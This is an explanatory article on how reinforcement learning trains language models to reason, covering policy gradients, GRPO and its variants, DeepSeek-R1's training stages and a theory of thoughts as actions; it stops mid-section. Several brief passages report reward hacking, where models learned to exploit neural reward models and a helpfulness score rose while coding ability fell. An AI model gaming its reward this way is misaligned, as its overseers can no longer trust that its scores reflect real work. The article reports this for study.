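# Reinforcement learning as a source of self-reflection and agency in language models

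## What is the feedback loop, and what do reflection and agency mean for a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Since 2024, developers have used it to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the results of the models' own attempts. They began with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, then moved on to tasks that require many steps and tools such as a search engine or a command line.

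Language models trained with reinforcement learning often write "wait", recheck a step in their work and try another route. They also carry out long tasks with little guidance. Many researchers credit the training loop for both behaviors. Judging that claim requires defining its terms, because people use "reflection" and "agency" to mean different things, and a language model takes part in more than one kind of loop.

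### A robot with a battery

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery level is either high or low. At each step the robot observes the level and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

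Suppose the robot starts by choosing at random. Searching on a low battery sometimes brings a reward and sometimes ends in a rescue. The robot can improve without knowing how batteries work, by keeping a tally of what followed each choice and favoring the choices that led to more reward. Its rule for choosing is the policy, and the feedback loop is the cycle of observing, acting, collecting a reward and adjusting that policy.

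Researchers call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states S, here {high, low};
- a set of actions A, here search, wait and recharge;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), the score to expect from taking action a in state s;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the value of rewards that arrive later.

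A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is R₍t+1₎ + γR₍t+2₎ + γ²R₍t+3₎ and so on. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The discount can change which policy is best. Suppose, for illustration, that a search brings in 2 cans on average, a wait brings in 1, and each search has an even chance of taking the battery down a level. When the battery is low and γ = 0.5, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while recharging in order to search again is worth 1.6. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 10 and recharging about 12.4. Recharging earns nothing on the step itself, so it is the better choice only if later rewards count for enough.

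The robot's designer never has to specify when it should recharge. Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them and lose the game.

### The language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt x plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) to every possible next token. The transition is deterministic, since adding the chosen token to the end of the text gives the next state. The reward is zero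 at every step until the model emits a marker that ends the response, at which point the whole response receives a single score R(x, y), with no discount.

If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the model might write forty tokens of working and finish with 408. It receives a score of 1 only after the last token, and that score doesn't show which tokens helped it reach the correct answer.

Two features of this picture matter for reflection. First, the state contains the full text, so the model can use anything it has written, including its mistakes, when it picks the next token. Second, thinking counts as an action. Sutton and Barto had already allowed for actions that are "totally mental", such as choosing what to think about. For a language model, writing "let me check" is also an action, because the words change the state from which it picks the next token.

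How much text makes up one action is a modelling choice. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training stability, describes two widely used versions, one in which each token is an action and one in which the entire response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. Neither fits a model that uses tools. In the example text game in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model issues the command "go south" and the game replies that the model is standing in front of a garden. One action here is a short string of tokens, and the game does nothing until the command is complete. The reply also reveals only part of the game's state, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

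*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's actions into plain text, which doesn't change the outside world, and tool calls or commands, which fetch new information or change something. Its formulation restores the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and allows rewards for partial progress as well as for finishing the task.

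### Other ways to train the same model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. First, pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model to predict tokens in a much smaller set of example responses. In both stages, the model learns to imitate text that it did not generate itself during training.

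Training on human preferences works differently. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights towards higher scores.

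| Training | Text it uses | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages and other existing text | The actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | The actual next token |
| Human-feedback training | The model's own responses | A network that predicts human preferences |
| Training with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts | A fixed check, such as a matching answer or passing tests |

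So language models were learning from their own output before the reasoning models, whose developers changed where the score comes from. A reward model reflects the preferences of particular people, mostly contractors and researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing an answer with the correct answer, 408, avoids that dependence on preferences, but this kind of check works only where somebody can write one.

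Imitation trains a model on example responses, with whatever errors their writers left in, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, which include its own errors and whatever it wrote after making them. Attempts that recover from an error score better than those that don't, which is why we might suspect reinforcement learning of producing self-correction in particular.

### From the 1980s to tool-using agents

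Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the main ideas, mathematics and several central algorithms of reinforcement learning in papers from the 1980s onward, according to Communications of the ACM's *Barto, Sutton Announced as ACM 2024 A.M. Turing Award Recipients*. The large practical advances came decades later, after researchers combined those algorithms with deep neural networks.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with reinforcement learning. Other groups soon used the method to train language models to summarise text, and OpenAI extended it to following general instructions in 2022. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer.

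In 2025, research moved on to interaction over many turns. *RAGEN* (April 2025) replaced the single prompt and response with an ongoing exchange between model and environment, and *Agent-R1* (November 2025) provided a software framework for this training. Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than five hundred works appeared between the two. In January 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which can divide a task among a hundred sub-agents. Its successor, released in April, can use three hundred.

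### Reflective text and self-correction

The easiest way to study reflection is to count words that suggest it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) marks a response as self-reflective if it contains any of seventeen expressions, among them "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again". In the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" accounted for about 97% of the instances this method found. These revision markers show that a model has written in the style of a person reconsidering, but they don't show whether it reconsidered anything.

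Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, give a good reason to keep the two apart. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the cases "wait" still occurred fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens, and "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. A model can evidently get much better at mathematics without the vocabulary of second thoughts. (It might still be fixing errors without announcing them. A word count cannot tell.)

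The same team also tested what the word signals in models that use it. They gave a model two versions of a solution's opening steps, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. If the marker appears equally often in both conditions, it carries no information about errors, however frequent it is.

Self-correction is the stricter notion and concerns answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) compares a model's answers before and after it reviews its own work, and separates the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones. An assessment of self-correction has to count both. If a model gets 80% of questions right at first, then keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones on review, its final score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80, the same as before the review. An observer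 who looked only at the fixes would see one in five wrong answers corrected and could easily conclude that the review was helping.

The two notions also differ in practice. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that what reasoning models write after reaching an answer is mostly shallow monitoring and rarely leads to a substantive revision.

### Acting on feedback and having aims

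"Agency" is similarly ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A coding model meets this definition when it runs the tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. Researchers can measure this kind of agency directly by setting a task in which the obvious plan fails and seeing what the model does next.

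Goal-directedness further requires that a stable aim explain a system's behaviour across different situations. The coding model got its aim from the prompt, and with another prompt it would pursue something else, perhaps just as well. If it had an aim of its own, it would tend towards the same outcome in many settings where nobody had asked for it. A system could be extremely capable over long tasks without having such an aim.

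Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, in its environment, because it defines the task. Training a network against a reward therefore does not establish that the finished network contains a representation of the reward, let alone a preference for it. The standard language of reinforcement learning makes this easy to miss. Under Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, so every agent has a goal by definition.

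Zhang and colleagues define agentic reinforcement learning partly as training that "endows" models with planning, tool use and self-reflection. This definition includes a causal claim, and a reader who accepts it as terminology accepts that claim without the experiments needed to test it.

### Three loops

A model that gets a programming problem wrong on its first try might reach working code in several ways, and people describe all of them as learning from a mistake.

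The model might catch the error within a single reasoning trace. It writes a line, then writes that the index is off by one, and continues from there. Each token becomes part of the state, so the remark influences everything after it. The model doesn't retain the discovery after the conversation ends.

A harness, the program around a model that builds its prompts and runs its tools, might help instead. It runs the faulty code, pastes the error message into the context and prompts the model to try again. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the model write notes on its failures for use in later attempts. The weights stay fixed throughout, so deleting the added text also removes the improvement. Van Duijn and colleagues nevertheless describe some systems of this type as doing reinforcement learning at inference time (while the model is in use), which shows how easily the terms are conflated.

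What the harness adds to the context affects how a model revises its answer. An error message gives the model new information from outside, unlike a bare request to think again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revision after such a request behaves like generating a fresh answer. Researchers still disagree about whether models can reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

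The third possibility is training. Developers collect many attempts, score them, and change the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. They can then discard the problem, the code and the error message, and the change will remain in every later conversation. This suggests a simple way to check any report that a model has learned from experience, by clearing the context and seeing whether the improvement remains.

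Training can also affect the other two loops, because in the attempts it scores, the model may catch an error or respond sensibly to a failed test. The claim that reinforcement learning produces reflection means that weight updates, guided only by scores, make such corrections more likely in later attempts.

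## How does reinforcement learning train a reasoning model?

Those weight updates come from a short cycle of sampling, checking and adjusting. Lambert notes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that a training program may repeat the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

Suppose a weak model gets the earlier example, 17 × 24, right about a quarter of the time. The training program gives it the question eight times. The model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so the attempts differ. Two end in the correct answer, 408, and the other six end in wrong numbers such as 398 and 418.

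A checker then scores each attempt. Developers usually have the model put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a simple text search can find the number however the model reached it. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against tests. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The model gets a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Any program that works passes the tests, so the method's usual name refers to "verifiable" rewards rather than to a single true answer.

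The check covers only the final answer, so a response can score 1 for a lucky guess after muddled reasoning, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of otherwise sound reasoning.

Finally, the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Correct attempts score above the average and wrong ones below it, so the program changes the weights to make every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

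### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the model's weights. The expected reward on a question x is

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Changing the weights changes the policy π but not the checker R. So the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest, is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Nobody can add up all possible responses. But calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and this turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself produces:

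∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The program estimates the policy gradient by sampling some attempts, multiplying each attempt's ∇log π by its score, and averaging the results. The checker doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a compiler, a test suite or anything else that returns a number.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

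log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

One score multiplies every term in that sum, whichever tokens earned it.

With scores of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, because the formula multiplies them by zero. Subtracting a baseline b from every score solves this. The difference R − b, called the advantage, is negative for an attempt that did worse than the baseline. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇log π averages to zero. A good baseline also makes the estimate less noisy.

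### GRPO

Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice for training on human preferences, uses a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written response. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and the final reward is hard to predict when responses are long. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start of a long response, so the first half is a poor guide to the final reward.

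GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its mathematics model DeepSeekMath, drops the value model and compares the attempts with one another. This roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). That saving is GRPO's main advantage. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

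For a group of G attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the example, 2 of 8 attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantage of a correct attempt is three times as large in magnitude because correct attempts are a third as common as wrong ones.

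The full objective, which the program adjusts the weights to increase, adds two restraints:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢₜ } ]

- E is the average over questions and over the groups of attempts sampled for them.
- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The two sums average over the tokens of each attempt, then over the G attempts.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that token.
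- ε sets how far ρ may move before clipping takes effect.
- D is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, and β sets its weight.

The ratio ρ is needed because generating text is slow, and developers want more than one update from each batch of attempts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches, and made one update from each. During the first update, ρ equals 1. By the sixteenth, the weights have changed fifteen times, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated model.

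Clipping limits how far training on an attempt pushes the probability of each token in it. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the model wrote a token with probability 0.30. If the attempt was correct, training on that token raises its probability until it reaches 0.36, after which the token contributes nothing more to the gradient. If the attempt was wrong, training lowers the probability, and the token stops contributing at 0.24.

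DeepSeek used D = q − log q − 1 for the KL penalty, where q is the reference model's probability for an output divided by the current model's. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the current model makes an output twice as likely as the reference model does, q = 0.5 and D = 0.19. DeepSeek set the weight on D, called β, to 0.001, so the penalty restrains the model only lightly.

### When every attempt gets the same score

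If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, because no attempt did better or worse than the rest. Apart from the KL penalty, the group then contributes nothing to the update, even though it took as much compute to generate as any other.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result. For right-or-wrong rewards, and before clipping or the KL penalty has any effect, the update from one question is exactly

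g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where k is the number of correct attempts and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the averages of ∇log π over the correct and the wrong attempts. The size of the update thus depends on σ, the same standard deviation that appears in the advantage. It is 0 when the attempts all agree, 0.433 when 2 of 8 are correct, and at most 0.5, when they split evenly.

The direction reflects only what distinguishes the successes from the failures. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, for example, that sentence contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

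A model must therefore succeed occasionally before this training can improve it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a base model cannot improve on a problem if it never samples a correct answer. This may be why, as Lambert notes, reasoning training seems to have become practical only with leading models from about 2024.

Even a problem the model sometimes solves can take many attempts to learn from, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of G attempts is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that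 the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. Larger groups help, but they take more computation. Getting 95% of the gradient that an enormous group would give takes 11 attempts for a problem the model solves half the time, and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

### OpenAI's o1

Training on checked answers predates the reasoning models. Methods such as STaR and TRICE used correct answers to improve written reasoning in 2022 and 2023. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came in 2024 from Tülu 3, an open project that Lambert worked on. These earlier efforts were smaller in scale, or they improved mathematical ability but reduced general ability.

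OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, reported the first prominent result at scale. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when its most common answer out of 64 attempts was counted. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and separately with more time to think about each problem.

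OpenAI announced that through reinforcement learning o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". The announcement includes sample reasoning traces, but it has no measurement of corrections and no description of the algorithm, the reward or the training problems. OpenAI also chose to show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, partly to keep the option of monitoring that reasoning and partly for competitive advantage. Outsiders had to infer how o1 worked from hints. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 doesn't run a separate search program and that reinforcement learning had made it better at searching within its own chain of thought. This conclusion was reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

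### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; the version published in *Nature*) describes two models. The team trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with zero-RL, applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

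Every question came in the same short template, which described a conversation where an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, with the thinking and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The template included no advice on how to think and no mention of checking or reconsidering.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer with the correct one, or from running code against tests. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside the tags, so a group of attempts that are all wrong can still produce an update if some of them break the format. The team left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

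Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run took around 198 hours on 512 processors and cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the base model. The team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty slowed the model's drift without limiting how far it could eventually go.

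Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was used. Much stronger models have since surpassed these scores, but the size of the gain within one training run is still relevant. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the MATH competition problems, which have five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

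### Longer responses and the word "wait"

The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, although no part of the reward depended on length. Guo and colleagues describe increasing reflection and exploration of alternative solutions, and they single out one episode from an intermediate version of the model. It was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had squared both sides twice when it wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The authors call this an "aha moment" and link it to a sudden increase in the word "wait". They present it as evidence that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. The excerpt they printed breaks off before the model reaches an answer, so it shows a model reconsidering without showing whether that helped. (Other researchers dispute that training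 created the behavior, since Liu and colleagues found similar passages in the base model.)

The supplement also reports counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose five- to seven-fold over the run. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

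These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Kou and colleagues note that the counts aren't adjusted for length, so a response five times as long would contain about five times as many of these words even if the model wrote in the same way. "But" and "however" are also common in text where nothing is being reconsidered. The spikes in "wait" came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and average length both jumped at that point. The extra room may have encouraged the model to reconsider, or it may simply have let longer attempts finish and earn a reward. A single run can't separate these explanations when the spikes and the new limit came so close together.

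### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. Because its training covered only problems with checkable answers, the model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to address these problems, and reported the model's scores after each stage.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
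|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on example traces | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Codeforces is a programming contest site, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

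The few thousand example traces began as R1-Zero's output. The team kept correct and readable attempts, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, prompted another model to rewrite more in the same way, and had people check the results. They favored traces that included reflection and verification, and they chose the first person because users find it more engaging. "I" therefore appears far more often in R1's output than in R1-Zero's. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model too much. R1 learned its way of reflecting partly by imitation, so R1-Zero is better evidence about reinforcement learning.

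Fine-tuning on the traces improved instruction-following but lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points. The first reinforcement learning stage recovered most of that loss. It also included a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced coding performance. The team accepted this reduction to make the reasoning more readable.

The team next sampled many answers from the model they had just trained and kept the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, then fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME with no reinforcement learning of its own. It had learned by imitating the correct answers of a model that did have such training, so one model can acquire skills through reinforcement learning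 and another can then learn them from its written answers.

The last stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It mainly affected the quality of general answers, as the AlpacaEval column shows. The team used these reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer use, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a case of reward hacking.

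Despite its additional training stages, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Neither model could use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

### Later changes to the algorithm

Other teams soon found that the published recipe was not enough to reproduce the results. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. After several changes, they reached 50% in half the training steps, and they released their code and data.

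One problem was a loss of variety. During training the model's attempts at a question became nearly identical, and a group of identical attempts has nothing to compare. The team traced this to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while for a token already at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which is no limit at all. New approaches tend to begin with unlikely tokens, so the rule held back exactly the choices that needed room. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.2 kept the outputs varied. (DeepSeek had dealt with clipping more drastically, setting ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.)

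The biggest improvement in *DAPO* came from discarding groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect and sampling more questions until the batch was full. This raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. The team added its changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order, but it fits the fact that these groups provide no training signal, because every answer in them gets the same reward.

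Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO also favors long wrong answers over short wrong ones, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000, each token in the longer attempt gets a tenth of the penalty. Part of the growth in length that many people took for growing reflection could therefore be an artifact of the formula. When Liu and colleagues removed the division in their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy held up. It is less clear how far this explains R1-Zero, because the objective that Guo and colleagues published treats each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length. Yu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by giving every token in the batch equal weight.

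Scoring attempts that hit the length limit as failures penalizes sound reasoning for being long. Ignoring those attempts instead raised the AIME score in *DAPO* from 30% to 36%. Both teams also dropped the KL penalty. The penalty is useful with a learned reward model, which becomes unreliable when the policy's output moves far from the text the reward model was trained on, but a fixed check of the answer doesn't have this problem.

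Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, though the case for this change is less clear-cut. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the division inflates the advantages in groups that split 7 to 1 and so favors very easy and very hard questions over contested ones. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a question solved in 1 of 8 attempts gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split question's with the division and 44% as large without it, if the difference between right and wrong attempts is equally large in both questions. The evenly split question has the most influence either way, but the division gives hard questions a larger share. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved success on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Whether to divide seems to depend on how much a developer cares about hard problems.

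Removing these divisions also changes the size of every update, so comparisons between the two algorithms need care. According to calculations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the division by standard deviation can shrink the advantage by a factor of nearly three in groups of eight, while removing the division by length can make the training loss a thousand or more times larger.

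Work in 2026 has continued to give hard questions more weight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) showed that comparing attempts within a group gives a biased estimate of their advantages once groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are discarded. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. Among groups of eight attempts with at least one success and one failure, the average success rate is about 15%, so the problem looks easier than it is and a correct answer gets too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from DAPO and increases the size of the advantages on difficult questions.

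All these variants give every token in an attempt the same advantage. In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) argue that this reinforces filler and flawed steps as strongly as valid ones. Their method gives more weight to the tokens to which the final answer is most sensitive, measured inside the network, and still needs no human judgement of individual steps. Across five models, it improved accuracy over GRPO by an average of 3.60%.

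## Why would rewarding only the final answer produce reflection?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward did not depend on how the model reasoned inside its thinking tags, and that text changed nothing outside the model, so it is puzzling that its reasoning traces grew. The can-collecting robot also earns nothing for recharging, but it ends up with a full battery. Writing "let me check that" seems only to use a few more tokens.

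One theory explains why a model would think at all before answering, and another explains why it would reconsider an answer it has already reached.

### Thoughts as actions

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines thinking as actions that neither earn reward nor change the environment, but lead the agent to act in a way that earns more reward later. "Model-free" means the agent learns from its rewards without learning to predict how its environment will respond.

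Their *thought Markov decision process* adds three things to the usual states, actions, rewards and discount:

- a set of thought states;
- a set of thought actions;
- a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state.

At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action can change the environment and earn a reward, but it doesn't change the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward. The policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so the agent may act differently after a thought even though the environment hasn't changed.

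For a language model, the thought state is the working that the checker ignores, and the environment state is the question plus the answer. Whether writing the number 408 is a thought or an ordinary action depends on whether the model writes it in its working or in its answer.

Hanna and Corrado assume that thoughts have predictable effects, as adding a token to a text does. They also assume that some reward is always reachable and that no reward is negative, since an agent could otherwise postpone a penalty forever by thinking. The discount γ applies to thoughts as it does to other actions.

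Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks (their Proposition 4). Asked for 17 × 24, it would answer 408 immediately. To see why, suppose an optimal policy took three thoughts before acting. With γ = 0.9, the delay would reduce the action's value to 0.9³, or 73%, of its immediate value. But a policy may assign any action to any state, so another policy could take the same action at once and get its full value. The policy with three thoughts was therefore not optimal.

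### When a thought is worth the delay

Training starts from a policy that is far from optimal, and a thought can help such a policy. Hanna and Corrado study policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the value of every state under the current policy, then changes the policy to take the most valuable action in each state.

The value of being in environment state s and thought state τ is v(s, τ). A thought that leads from τ to τ′ has value γ v(s, τ′), and policy iteration selects it only if this exceeds the value of the best ordinary action. It follows that if policy iteration replaces an ordinary action with a thought, then v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ) (Theorem 5), which means the model must already act better after the thought than before it.

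Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the model can expect a reward of 0.8 if it acts after a thought. Thinking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is better than acting immediately if the expected reward for doing so is 0.5, but worse if it is 0.75. A thought must therefore improve the model's next action by enough to offset the delay, which at this discount means raising the expected reward by more than a ninth. The same rule determines when to stop thinking.

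Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theorem with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. In one thought state the agent walks left, and in the other it walks right. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the bad thought state first thinks, which switches it to the good state, and then walks to the reward. After four rounds it walks right without thinking when it is near the reward, but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds it never thinks. Thinking let the agent use a good way of acting that its policy already contained, until it learned to act that way directly.

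Thoughts can also make the first rewards easier to find. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time when it answers at once and 60% of the time when it writes out its working first, which it does unprompted in one attempt out of ten. Then 6% of all attempts include working and succeed, which is three times the success rate of answering at once. Hanna and Corrado prove a version of this for tasks with a single goal. Finding early rewards matters for GRPO because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal.

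### Tests on open models and in a small grid

To see whether real models meet the theorem's condition, Hanna and Corrado tested eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on sums of five four-digit numbers. They gave each model 1,000 prompts that stopped at the equals sign and 1,000 that continued with working, which reduced, for example, 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850 step by step to 20018 + 6850.

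No model got more than 7.2% of the sums right without the working, but with it, scores ranged from 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

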